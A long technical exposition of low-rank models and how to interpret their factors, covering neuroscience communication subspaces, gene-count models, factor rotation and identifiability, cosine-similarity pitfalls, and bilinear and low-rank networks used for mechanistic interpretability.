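Neuroscientists widely adopted the method after *Cortical Areas Interact through a Communication Subspace* (Semedo, 2019) used it to study how brain areas influence each other. V1 is the first area of the cortex to process visual signals, and V2 receives much of its input from V1. Semedo asked whether every pattern of activity in V1 affects V2, or only a few.

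The doctoral thesis *Inter-area communication in the brain* (Semedo, 2018), an earlier account of the work, describes recordings from three anaesthetised macaques, with 88 to 159 neurons in V1 and 24 to 37 in V2. The monkeys saw drifting stripes in eight orientations, 400 times each. Semedo counted each neuron's spikes in each tenth of a second and subtracted its average response to that stimulus at that point in the showing, which left only the fluctuations from one showing to the next. Five recording sessions with eight orientations each gave 40 data sets, each with 4,000 rows.

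A low rank is hard to interpret without a comparison, so Semedo also set aside some V1 neurons, matched to the V2 neurons in number and firing rate, and predicted both groups from the remaining V1 neurons. Semedo chose the rank using the one-standard-error rule.

| Average over 40 data sets | Predicting V2 | Predicting other V1 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Variance predicted by the full linear model | 15.2% | 12.9% |
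| Variance predicted by reduced-rank regression | 15.0% | 12.3% |
| Rank needed | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Shared dimensions in the predicted group's own activity | 5.0 | 3.7 |

About two factors were enough to predict V2 as well as the full model did. Fewer of V2's dimensions than the V1 group's were predictable from V1, but not because V2's activity was less varied. A separate factor analysis, shown in the last row, found more shared dimensions in V2 than in the V1 group. Semedo calls the few V1 patterns that predict V2 a communication subspace, and proposes that the brain could use such subspaces to pass some signals on to an area while keeping others private.

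Leaving out the three best-predicted V2 neurons in each data set did not change the average rank, so the factors were not just predicting a few individual neurons. In simulated data with a quadratic relationship between the areas, the method still recovered approximately the right rank. The largest shared fluctuations in V1 were not the ones that best predicted V2, so principal component regression would have started with the wrong patterns.

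The figure of 2.2 is less certain than the difference between the areas. With only 100 showings per stimulus instead of 400, Semedo found about one factor for both groups, and the difference between the groups grew with more data. Wu and Pillow re-analysed one session, with 111 V1 and 37 V2 neurons, and found the best predictions of V2 at rank 4 without a penalty and at rank 7 with a ridge penalty. They chose the rank with the highest score, which explains part of the difference from Semedo's figure. But the penalty alone raised the rank, so the rank can't be read as the number of channels between the two areas.

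The 15 per cent is low in absolute terms, but much of the rest may be unpredictable. Semedo simulated V2 activity that depended linearly on the recorded V1 neurons and added random spiking. The linear model scored about 70 per cent as high on the real V2 data as on the simulated data.

A more serious problem is the word "communication". Wu and Pillow consider it misleading, and point out that the same kind of correlation would arise if a third area drove both V1 and V2, or if signals ran from V2 back to V1. Finding out what one area does to another requires an intervention. *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas* reports experiments in mice in which researchers briefly silenced V1 or a higher visual area while recording from the other. Each area affected the other, but the set of affected neurons changed within a tenth of a second. A single coefficient matrix fitted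 to a whole second of activity would average over such changes.

### Counts and gene expression

Squared error is a poor measure for small counts, such as the number of RNA molecules from each gene that a sequencing machine detects in a single cell. Most of these counts are zero or close to it, and their variance grows with their mean. Kapner and Miller (2026), in *Reduced-rank generalized bilinear models*, apply the rank limit to a model made for such data. Their table Y has one row per gene and one column per cell, and they model the logarithm of the expected counts as

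log E[Y] = XAᵀ + BZᵀ + XCZᵀ + UΣVᵀ

Here Z describes the cells, for example which treatment each one received, and B contains the effect of each treatment on each gene. X describes the genes. In the simplest case it is a column of ones, so A sets an overall level for each cell and C gives each treatment's average effect over all genes. The last term is a low-rank table that captures variation from unrecorded sources, such as differences between cell types. The counts follow a Poisson distribution around their expected values, or a negative binomial distribution if they vary more than a Poisson allows.

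The new element is the low-rank factorization B = QΛRᵀ. R measures how strongly each treatment acts on each factor, Q measures how strongly each factor acts on each gene, and Λ measures how large each factor is. Effects multiply the expected count, just as effects in logistic regression multiply the odds.

The three-step solution no longer applies, because the Pythagorean split holds only for squared error. Kapner and Miller instead update Q, Λ and R in turn, along with the other parameters, and use an SVD to bring B back to the chosen rank as they go. They found that this works better than the simpler method of estimating a full B first and reducing its rank afterwards.

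To choose the rank, Kapner and Miller split every count between a training table and a test table. For a count of 7, they toss a fair coin seven times, then put the number of heads in the training table and the number of tails in the test table. They can't hold out some of the cells instead, because each cell has its own parameters, which the model could not learn without that cell's data. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the two tables are independent and each has half the original mean. In simulations with Poisson counts, the rank with the lowest test error was the correct one in all 100 runs. With negative binomial counts, a fair coin leaves the two tables correlated, so the counts need a different splitting rule that depends on the amount of extra variation.

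In other simulations, the reduced-rank model estimated B more accurately than the full model, and its advantage grew with the number of treatments. This is expected because Kapner and Miller generated B with all but a few factors shrunk to a hundredth of their size. Real treatment effects may be less concentrated in a few factors.

They also fitted the model to 10,881 pancreatic cancer cells that other researchers had exposed to 68 signalling proteins found around tumours. With 15,876 genes, restricting B to rank 4 reduces its free parameters from more than a million to about 64,000. Proteins involved in inflammation, such as interferon gamma and interleukin-1, had large weights on the first factor. Proteins that regulate immune responses and tissue repair, including TGF-beta and interleukin-4, had large weights on the second.

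Kapner and Miller report that many of these results agree with the original study, which needed a chain of separate methods to get them. The agreement is loose in places. For example, they match their first factor to that study's interleukin-4 and interleukin-13 programme, but they also list interleukin-4 among the proteins with a large weight on the second factor. The model doesn't yet give margins of error for Q or R, so readers can't tell which of the thousands of gene weights in a factor are distinguishable from zero.

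## Making the factors of a low-rank model readable

Even a perfectly estimated low-rank model does not determine what its factors mean, because infinitely many sets of factors produce the same table. Suppose three students take three tests, and each score is the student's verbal ability times the test's verbal weight, plus the student's numerical ability times the test's numerical weight. The first two columns below give made-up values for these factors, and the last two give another pair of factors.

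| | Verbal | Numerical | Rotated 1 | Rotated 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 0 | 3 | −4 |
| Ben | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Cal | 5 | 5 | 7 | −1 |
| Reading | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | −1.6 |
| Algebra | 0 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Word problems | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | −0.2 |

The rotation turns each pair (a, b) into (0.6a + 0.8b, −0.8a + 0.6b). Ann's reading score is 5 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 10 with the original factors and 3 × 1.2 + (−4) × (−1.6) = 10 with the rotated ones. The other eight scores agree too, so we cannot tell from the scores which pair of factors is right.

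Rotations are only part of the freedom. If M = UVᵀ, then for any invertible matrix C

M = (UC)(C⁻¹Vᵀ)

With k factors, C has k² entries, which is why nine of the 450 numbers in the rank-3 regression were redundant. The data can determine the product UVᵀ, so it is identifiable, but they can't determine U and V individually. An analyst who wants to interpret U and V has to add an assumption.

### Perpendicular factors and varimax

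The SVD is almost always unique because it requires perpendicular factors on both sides and orders them by size. For the students' table, the first factor gives all three tests the same weight, and the second is reading minus algebra. One could call them general performance and a leaning towards words. These factors describe the table correctly but are not the two abilities that generated it. The test weights of those abilities, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1), are not perpendicular.

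Varimax, which the psychologist Henry Kaiser published in 1958, keeps the space that the SVD found and rotates the axes within it. If U now holds one side's singular vectors, it looks for the rotation R that makes the squared entries of UR as uneven as possible. This amounts to

maximise Σᵢₖ ([UR]ᵢₖ)⁴

When the sum of squares is fixed, the sum of fourth powers is larger if a few weights are large and the rest are near zero. For the three tests, the best rotation raises this sum from 0.83 to 1.42 and gives weights of (0.91, −0.09, 0.41) and (−0.09, 0.91, 0.41). The original verbal weights, scaled to length one, are (0.89, 0, 0.45). Varimax comes close to the original weights but cannot match them exactly, because it keeps the factors perpendicular.

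Statisticians long regarded such rotations as a matter of taste. Anderson and Rubin proved in 1956 that all rotations fit equally well if the factors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) points out that the Gaussian is a special case. Independent Gaussian factors form a round cloud of points, which looks the same from every angle. By a theorem of James Clerk Maxwell, no other distribution of independent variables has this property, so if independent factors are not Gaussian, the shape of their cloud carries some information about the axes.

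Rohe and Zeng prove that, as the table grows, varimax finds the true factors, apart from their order and signs, if the factors are independent and have heavier tails than a Gaussian. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are. It is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the squared variance, and it must be larger than 3, the value for a Gaussian. Rohe and Zeng also prove that any factor that is zero in more than five-sixths of cases has heavy enough tails. For example, a newspaper topic that is either present or absent, and present in one article in twenty, has a kurtosis of about 18.

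This result also justifies a check that the psychologist Louis Thurstone recommended in the 1940s, which is to plot the factors against each other in pairs. If most points lie near the origin or along two streaks, the axes should follow the streaks. If the points form a round cloud, the analyst should be wary of interpreting the factors at all. Rohe and Zeng found such streaks in a table of 300,000 *New York Times* articles and 102,660 words, and varimax aligned the axes with them. They first had to discard twelve of the 50 leading components because a few unusual articles dominated those twelve.

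Independence is a strong assumption and a doubtful one for abilities, since students who read well also tend to do well in mathematics. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) adds that success depends on the number of cases, the number of factors and how far the tails depart from a Gaussian's. A later variant, in *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023), finds the rotation one row at a time but also assumes independence.

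Independent component analysis (ICA) also relies on independent, non-Gaussian factors. It rescales the principal components to equal variance and searches for the rotation that makes them as independent as possible. Unlike varimax, it can use light tails as well as heavy ones. The answer is unique up to order, sign and scale if at most one factor is Gaussian. If all the factors are Gaussian, ICA fails even when they are independent. In simulated brain recordings with a slow rhythm and a faster one, both Gaussian, ICA mixed the two. Oscillation component analysis, the method of *A dynamic generative model can extract interpretable oscillatory components*, separated them because it assumes that each factor has its own rhythm.

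### Non-negative factors, sparse factors and actual rows

Non-negative matrix factorisation requires every weight in both factor matrices to be zero or more. It suits counts, pixel brightness and other data that cannot be negative. As Dyer and Kording explain, the factors can't cancel each other, so they tend to be parts that add up to a whole. Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung made the method popular by using it to split face images into pieces such as eyes and mouths. Their algorithm starts from random positive weights and repeatedly multiplies each one by a positive ratio, which lowers the error without producing a negative number. Different starting weights can lead to different factors.

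In the students' example, the requirement rules out the rotated factors because they have negative weights. It leaves only the original two abilities, though their order and scale can still change. No other factors are possible because Ann and the reading test involve only verbal ability, while Ben and the algebra test involve only numerical ability. If every student had some of both abilities and every test needed some of both, one could mix the factors slightly and keep all weights positive.

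*Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* (2026) states in general form that if the weight vectors on each side span the whole range of non-negative combinations, non-negativity leaves the factors free only to be reordered and rescaled. In a finite table, this means each factor needs a row and a column in which it appears alone. In 2003, David Donoho and Victoria Stodden studied a related condition, separability, and also required data in which the parts occur in every combination. In text, one can look for words that occur with only one topic, but for many tables nobody can say in advance whether such pure cases exist.

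Sparse methods look for factors with few non-zero weights, usually by adding a lasso penalty. Rohe and Zeng distinguish two assumptions that are both called sparsity. Modern sparse principal component analysis assumes that the components themselves have many zeros, whereas varimax assumes only that they do after a rotation. In the students' table, the first component has no zeros, so a penalty strong enough to create some would worsen the fit, while a rotation leaves the fit unchanged. Whether a sparse solution is unique depends on where the zeros are. Thurstone listed five conditions that he thought were probably sufficient for uniqueness, including that every row should have at least one zero.

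A CUR decomposition uses a table's own rows and columns instead of abstract factors. It approximates the table by the product CUR, where C contains a few of the columns, R contains a few of the rows, and U is a small matrix that connects them. For the students' table, C can be the columns for reading and algebra, and R can be the rows for Ann and Ben. The four scores where they cross form the matrix diag(10, 10), and U is its inverse, diag(0.1, 0.1). The product reproduces the table exactly and expresses Cal's scores as the sum of Ann's and Ben's, a description that a teacher can understand without knowing any linear algebra.

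CUR reproduces a table exactly when the entries where the chosen rows and columns cross have the same rank as the whole table. For noisy data, it is less accurate than an SVD of the same rank. The choice of rows and columns is also not unique, since Ann and Cal would have worked as well as Ann and Ben. Some algorithms pick rows and columns at random, favouring those with large entries, so a second run may pick different ones.

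### Waves that are not in the data

Wave-shaped principal components often mislead because they look meaningful and recur in every new sample. In a blog post with code, Konstantin (2012) took a single random vector, made 1,000 copies, each shifted by a random amount, and computed their principal components. The leading ones were almost perfect sine and cosine waves, although the original vector was noise.

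If all shifts are equally likely, the covariance between two points in time depends only on how far apart they are. Principal component analysis uses only the covariances, so sines and cosines are valid components whenever the covariances have this property. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives the same connection for physical systems with this symmetry in space.

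Small shifts of a single bump have a similar effect. If f(t) is the bump and s a small shift, then

f(t − s) ≈ f(t) − s f′(t) + ½ s² f″(t)

The largest differences between cases follow the slope f′, which goes up and then down. The next largest follow the curvature f″, which has three humps of alternating sign. Together they look like the first two in a family of waves. Dyer and Kording report that the phantom oscillations Maxwell Shinn described in 2023 also come from smooth signals shifted in time. In brain recordings, where responses often start a little earlier or later, such components are easy to mistake for a rhythm.

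Random walks, in which each step is random and adds to the last position, also produce smooth curves. According to a comment on the LessWrong forum post *the purposeful drunkard*, the first component explains at least about 61 per cent of a random walk's variance, a share that would normally count as evidence of structure. The post itself applies this to transformers, where each layer adds to the residual stream. If activations plotted from layer to layer look like a random walk, the analyst has found no pattern in how the layers process the data. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* lists earlier cases, including periodic patterns in a 1994 book on human genetics and loops in network parameters during training.

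To test whether a wave is real, one can look for several cycles in the individual recordings. One can also simulate signals that are equally smooth but do not oscillate, and analyse them the same way. If the simulated signals give the same components, the components are not evidence of a rhythm.

### Similarities that depend on an arbitrary scale

Recommender systems and search engines often describe items by their factor weights and compare them by cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of two items' weights, divided by the product of the lengths of their weight vectors. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Rotating the factors doesn't change it, but rescaling a factor does. In the students' example, reading, with weights (2, 0), and word problems, with weights (1, 1), have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Multiplying the tests' numerical weights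 by ten and dividing the students' numerical abilities by ten leaves every score the same but lowers the similarity to 0.10. Dividing the weights by ten and multiplying the abilities by ten instead raises it to 0.995.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show that the penalty used in training decides whether this matters. Their model approximates a table X, with one row per user and one column per item, by XABᵀ. The rows of XA describe the users and the rows of B the items. They compare two common penalties:

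penalty on the product: λ‖ABᵀ‖²

penalty on each side: λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Rescaling that cancels out in the product doesn't change the penalty on the product, so the cosines are arbitrary. With as many factors as items, one permissible scaling makes every item completely dissimilar to all others. Penalizing the user and item sides separately fixes the scale, because that penalty is smallest when each factor has the same length for users as for items. Steck and colleagues say nobody knows whether this scale gives the most meaningful similarities. Separate penalties may also reduce accuracy, since in earlier experiments models trained with the penalty on the product predicted new data better.

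They illustrated the problem with 20,000 simulated users and 1,000 items in five clusters. Three scalings of the same 50-factor model gave very different item similarities, and the model with separate penalties gave yet another set. Their suggested remedies include training on cosine similarity directly and comparing rows of the reconstructed table XABᵀ, which does not depend on the scaling.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from the training. Requiring item vectors to have length one during training removes the freedom to rescale the factors, whereas dividing by the length afterwards does not. This holds if the vectors are varied enough, but the proof overlooks cases where they are not. For example, if every item had weights of ±0.71 on two factors, one could stretch one factor and shrink the other while keeping all lengths at one. *Low-Interaction-Rank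 Learning* rules out such cases and proves that, when the vectors on both sides have length one, the only freedom left is to rotate the factors. The cosines then have definite values, but a reader still can't interpret the individual weights.

The scale also affects published comparisons of word vectors. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* demonstrates this with GloVe, a set of vectors learned from which words occur together. Researchers score such vectors by correlating the cosines between them with human ratings of word similarity. Rescaling the 300 dimensions raised GloVe's score from 0.601 to 0.679 on one test and from 0.371 to 0.560 on another. These gains are inflated because the scales were tuned on the test pairs, and most random scalings lowered the score. Still, a difference of a few hundredths between two methods may come from the scale alone. *Gauge Freedom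 and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) recommends prioritizing quantities that no invertible mixing can change, such as the model's predictions.

A reader can also split a cosine into its parts. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) first applies ICA, which gives axes on which most words have weights near zero. The cosine of two words is then a sum with one term per axis, and the large terms show what the words have in common. However, ICA normally gives every axis the same variance, which is again a choice of scale.

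### Checking whether the factors are stable

Before naming any factors, an analyst can check how far they depend on chance:

1. Refit the model from, say, 20 random starting points and keep the runs whose error is close to the lowest.
2. Refit it on random samples of the rows, or on two separate halves, with all preparation of the data repeated each time.
3. Match the factors between each pair of fits. Compute the absolute cosine between every factor in one fit and every factor in the other, using the column weights, and choose the one-to-one matching with the highest total.
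4. Report the typical and the lowest agreement for each factor separately, along with the agreement between the reconstructed tables.
5. Shuffle each column separately, which destroys the relationships between columns, and repeat the whole procedure.

If the reconstructed tables agree but the factors do not, the model probably has a rotation problem, which a different assumption may solve. If the tables also disagree, the model has too little data or too many factors.

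The cosine between two random directions in a space of N columns rarely exceeds 3.3/√N in absolute value, the cut-off used in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*. For 400 columns, the cut-off is 0.165. Non-negative factors have much larger cosines by chance because none of their weights are negative, so shuffled data give a fairer baseline.

Shuffling can also test whether a factor is larger than expected by chance. *Theory and evidence of amplitude control by frequency detuning* shuffles the data 10,000 times, and its p-value is the fraction of shuffles in which a component explains more variance than in the real data. The online course notes from SOCR teach parallel analysis, which chooses the number of components by keeping those that are larger than random data would produce. For recordings over time, shuffling the time points is too lenient because it destroys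 the smoothness, so almost any smooth signal will pass. Simulated smooth signals are a better comparison.

### Spectral-radius dimensionality reduction

A proposal on LessWrong takes reproducibility as a sign of interpretability in its own right. It concerns L₂,d-spectral radius dimensionality reduction (LSRDR), which replaces a list of large square matrices A₁, …, Aᵣ with a list of smaller ones X₁, …, Xᵣ of size d × d. For real matrices, the method maximises the similarity

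ρ(Σⱼ Aⱼ ⊗ Xⱼ) / √[ρ(Σⱼ Aⱼ ⊗ Aⱼ) ρ(Σⱼ Xⱼ ⊗ Xⱼ)]

The product ⊗ replaces each entry of the first matrix with that entry times the second matrix. The spectral radius ρ is the size of a matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is roughly the factor by which vectors grow each time they are multiplied by the matrix, after many multiplications. The similarity lies between 0 and 1 and works like a cosine for lists of matrices. When d = 1, the X's are numbers, and the method looks for the weighted sum of the A's with the largest spectral radius, where the weight vector has length one.

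According to the proposal, repeated training usually ends at the same result. More precisely, the X's usually have the form λRAⱼS, and the product SR is the same projection each time. A second algorithm, which does not use gradients, typically reaches the same result. The proposal argues that such a model is easier to interpret because it depends only on the data, not on the random numbers used to start training.

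Gradient ascent can end at a local peak that is not the best one. For example, with A₁ = diag(3, 0), A₂ = diag(0, 2) and d = 1, the weights (1, 0) give a similarity of 1, but (0, 1) is also a local peak, with a similarity of 2/3, and gradient ascent from a random direction ends there more than a third of the time. Keeping the best of several runs would solve the problem in this case. The X's are also not unique, because replacing every Xⱼ by CXⱼC⁻¹ leaves the similarity unchanged. Their individual entries are therefore arbitrary, and a reader has to interpret the projection instead.

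The SVD is unique in almost every case, but its factors can still be hard to read. It gives plaid patterns for a photograph, and for shifted noise it gives waves that aren't in the data. CUR often gives several answers for the same matrix, and a person can read any of them. Uniqueness does make a model easier to study, because two people who examine it will be looking at the same factors.

In the discussion of LSRDR, a commenter asked what interpretability it offers and requested a comparison with a transformer's embedding on performance and interpretability. The commenter said even results on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, would be useful. The author pointed to an earlier post on word embeddings and proposed other tests, such as evaluating ciphers, but did not provide the comparison.

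## Building stronger models from linear parts

Suppose a linear model scores film reviews by adding 2 for "good" and subtracting 2 for "bad". It can give "not" only one weight. If that weight is −4, "not good" correctly scores −2, but "not bad" scores −6. A neural network can get both right, but because it is nonlinear, we can't multiply its matrices together to see what the whole network does. Some designs restrict the nonlinearity to a form that linear algebra can still analyze.

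### Letting each token choose a matrix

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a list of numbers, the state, which it updates at every step. The update normally includes a nonlinearity. Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, removed it and gave each token its own matrix W and its own constants b:

hₜ = W(xₜ) hₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ)

logitsₜ = R hₜ + c

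Here xₜ is the token at step t, hₜ is the state, and R and c turn the state into logits. For the film reviews, the state needs only two numbers, a score and a flag. "Not" sets the flag to 1. "Good" adds 2 − 4 × flag to the score, "bad" adds −2 + 4 × flag, and both words then reset the flag to 0. "Not good" therefore scores −2 and "not bad" scores 2, although every update is linear in the state.

Substituting each update into the next one splits the prediction exactly into one term per earlier token. The token at step s contributes

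R W(xₜ) W(xₜ₋₁) … W(xₛ₊₁) b(xₛ)

to the logits at step t, and c and the starting state supply the rest. In "not good", the word "good" contributes 2 and "not" contributes −4. The formula contains the matrices of the tokens after s but not of those before it, so "good" contributes 2 whatever came earlier, and the whole interaction counts towards "not". The sum is exact, but this way of dividing the credit comes from the reading order.

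Foerster and colleagues trained the network to predict the next character of Wikipedia text reduced to 26 letters and the space. The table lists its error and that of the LSTM, the standard recurrent network at the time, in bits per character (lower is better).

| Parameters | 80,000 | 320,000 | 1.28 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched affine network | 1.92 | 1.71 | 1.58 |
| LSTM | 1.85 | 1.68 | 1.59 |

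A linear network with the same matrix for every character scored 3.1 bits at any size, so switching matrices by character accounts for nearly all of the switched network's performance. On a larger and more varied text collection, the switched network reached 1.36 bits with 41 million parameters, while an LSTM with 44 million reached 1.1. These results predate the transformer and, as measures of performance, are mainly of historical interest.

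Splitting predictions into contributions helps explain them individually. After "annual reve", the next letter could be the "r" of "reverse" or the "n" of "revenue". The contributions from "reve" alone make "r" more likely, but adding those from "annual" changes the prediction to "n". On average, contributions shrink quickly over about ten characters and slowly after that, and giving the network more than ten characters of history hardly improved its predictions.

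Foerster and colleagues fully explained only a much smaller network. It tracked how deeply two types of bracket were nested, up to five levels, and reported the depths one step late. Because the updates are linear, rotating the state into new coordinates does not change what the network does. In suitable coordinates, the 35 numbers of the state were markers for the current depths, markers for the previous depths, and 11 numbers that did nothing. The matrix for an opening bracket moved the marker for that type of bracket up one place.

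Vocabulary size limits the design more than text length does. With the 729 pairs of characters as tokens, the LSTM did better at equal size, at 3.40 bits per pair against 3.55. Because each token has its own matrix, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a state of 1,000 numbers would require 50 billion matrix entries. The split into contributions from earlier characters stays exact at any size, but a thousand characters produce a thousand contributions, each passed through a long product of matrices. The design still matters in theory, since a later theorem links it to the outputs of ordinary language models.

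### Recurrent networks with a few shared variables

One can also keep the nonlinearity and limit the rank of the connections. Neuroscientists often model a brain circuit as N units that obey

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ tanh(xⱼ) + Iᵢ

where xᵢ is the total input current to unit i, tanh squeezes it to between −1 and 1, J holds the strengths of the connections and Iᵢ is an input from outside. In *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017) studied networks in which J is a random matrix plus a matrix of low rank.

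Without the random part, a rank-one J has entries mᵢnⱼ/N. The sum in the equation then equals κmᵢ, where κ is the average of nⱼ tanh(xⱼ) over all units. All units receive the same number κ, each scaled by its own mᵢ. Once the network settles, xᵢ = κmᵢ + Iᵢ, so the activity of thousands of units lies in a plane, and a single equation determines where:

κ = (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ tanh(κmⱼ + Iⱼ)

For example, let every m be 1, every n be 2 and the outside input be zero. The equation becomes κ = 2 tanh κ, which has the solutions 0, 1.92 and −1.92. The slightest disturbance drives the network away from 0 to one of the other two, where it stays. An outside input above about 0.53 to every unit removes the negative solution, so if the input lasts long enough, the network settles at 1.92 after it ends. The network can therefore store one bit. If every n is 0.5 instead, the only solution is 0 and the network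 cannot store a bit. We can work this out from m and n without running a simulation.

If J has rank K, the network has K such shared variables. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic designed rank-two networks for a task in which a cue determines which of two stimulus features the network should accumulate evidence about. Single units responded in varied and mixed ways, as real neurons do, although two variables driven by the connections carried out the computation. The random part of the connections adds activity in all other directions and makes the activity chaotic if it is strong enough. The low-rank description therefore works best when the random connections are weak.

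Low rank limits the number of variables but not how complicated their behaviour can be. According to *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (2020), a rank-R network can approximate any dynamical system with R variables if its units fall into enough populations, each with its own pattern of connections. One can draw a two-variable system in full as arrows on a sheet of paper, but three variables are enough for chaos, and a ten-variable system can't be drawn this way.

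Finding the states where a network can come to rest also becomes harder as the rank grows. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues, 2024) shows how to find all of them when the nonlinearity consists of straight pieces. If each of 100 units has one bend, and each unit can be on either side of its bend, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, any of which could in principle contain a resting state. In a rank-two network without outside input, the bends are lines in a plane, and 100 lines divide a plane into at most 5,051 regions, so at most 5,051 combinations need checking. At rank ten, the maximum rises to about 2 × 10¹³.

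Most trained recurrent networks have connection matrices of full rank. Valente, Pillow and Ostojic (2022), in *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, introduced a method called LINT that fits a low-rank network to recorded activity, and the recordings can come from an artificial network as well as from a brain. To explain a trained network this way, an analyst can proceed as follows:

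1. Run the trained network on its task and record every unit.
2. Set up a second network with the same number of units and connections of rank K.
3. Adjust the second network's weights until each of its units reproduces the activity of its counterpart.
4. Repeat with larger K until the match on new trials stops improving.

If one knows the currents at every step, the equation for the change in x is linear in J, and step 3 becomes a reduced-rank regression. But small errors at each step can build up over a long run, which is a reason to train on whole runs with gradient descent instead. The conference poster *Inferring low-rank network models from neural activity* lists both approaches.

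Valente and colleagues tested the method on activity from low-rank networks, where it recovered the connections, and then applied it to full-rank networks. Another of their posters, *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural activity with low-rank networks*, describes the match as "neuron-by-neuron", a stricter requirement than matching the outputs. But a good match doesn't establish that the two networks have similar connections, because changing J in any direction that the recorded activity never enters doesn't affect the fit. Silencing the same units in both networks and comparing the effects would be a stronger test, because it pushes the activity into new directions.

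Some researchers work in the opposite order, starting with the simpler model. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) first identifies distinct memory mechanisms in low-rank networks, where they are easy to see, and then tests for them in networks without the low-rank restriction.

### Multiplying two weighted sums

Many current language models use feed-forward layers that compute two sets of weighted sums, pass one set through a curve called Swish, multiply the two sets entry by entry, and apply a final matrix. Engineers call this design SwiGLU. Removing the curve leaves a bilinear layer:

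output = P[(Wx) ⊙ (Vx)]

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each entry of (Wx) ⊙ (Vx) is a product of two weighted sums. If w and v are the matching rows of W and V, written as columns, then

(w·x)(v·x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x

The matrix wvᵀ contains more than the function needs. Its entry in row i and column j multiplies xᵢxⱼ, and the entry in row j and column i multiplies xⱼxᵢ, which is the same number, so only their average matters. Averaging the matrix with its transpose gives the symmetric matrix

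Q = ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ)

The product (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) has weight vectors w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1). Both rows of wvᵀ are (1, −1), and averaging this matrix with its transpose gives Q = diag(1, −1), so the function is x₁² − x₂².

An output of the whole layer adds up many such products, weighted by a row of P, and its Q is the same weighted sum of their symmetric matrices. Any symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions e₁, e₂, … of length one, the eigenvectors, which the matrix only stretches or flips. The stretching factors λ₁, λ₂, … are the eigenvalues. In terms of these,

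output = Σᵢ λᵢ(eᵢ·x)²

In the example, the eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with eigenvalues 1 and −1. Dropping the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues in absolute value gives the closest matrix of lower rank, as in the Eckart–Young theorem. Q is also identifiable, because two layers with different W and V compute the same output for every input exactly when their Q's are equal. An eigenvector contributes the same amount to the output for an input and its negative, because its dot product with the input is squared.

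Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained networks with one bilinear layer on the MNIST set of handwritten digits and computed a matrix Q for each digit. Most of the 512 eigenvalues were close to zero, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01 per cent. Drawn as images, the leading eigenvectors looked like strokes or whole digits. For the digit 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors responded to the top bar in different positions, and the next two responded to the bottom curve. Negative eigenvectors mostly responded to strokes that would make the image a different digit. The leading eigenvectors of separately trained networks had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, so they depended little on the starting weights.

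The eigenvectors also revealed a flaw in networks trained without added noise, which gave weight to pixels at the edge of the image that are almost always blank. Pearce and colleagues used these weights to construct patterns that, when added to the edge of an image, made the network misread it more often than random patterns did. Constructing the patterns did not require further training or running the network.

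In another test, a network had to detect whether an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or its photographic negative. One eigenvector dominated, and it looked like the target picture. The squared form suits this rule perfectly, though, since it gives the same output for a picture and its negative.

For language, Pearce and colleagues first trained a six-layer transformer with 33 million parameters on simple children's stories. Its individual activations have no obvious meaning, so they used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to represent each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers call these directions features and try to name them from the texts where they are active. One output feature of a bilinear layer made words such as "good" and "safe" more likely after a negation. Its Q had large entries for the pairing of a "not"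 feature with a feature for negative words, and very small entries for either feature alone, so both had to be active for the output feature to activate.

Two eigenvalues of this Q stood out, 0.62 and −0.66. A product of two inputs always gives such a pair, because

xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)²

The eigenvectors of a product are the sum and the difference of its two inputs. In this case, the table of interactions between named features is easier to read than the eigenvectors. The two leading eigenvectors alone gave values that correlated at 0.66 with the feature's actual activity, and at 0.76 on only the texts where it was active. Pearce and colleagues say that they picked a favourable example.

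They also looked at features in general, including those of two transformers with 162 and 335 million parameters trained on web text. With two eigenvectors per feature, most of the correlations were above 0.75, again counting only active cases, but a correlation of 0.75 leaves almost half the variance unexplained. The results also depended heavily on the sparse autoencoder. In one comparison, training it 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error hardly changed. The layer's weights stayed the same, so the number of eigenvectors needed depends partly on the features being examined.

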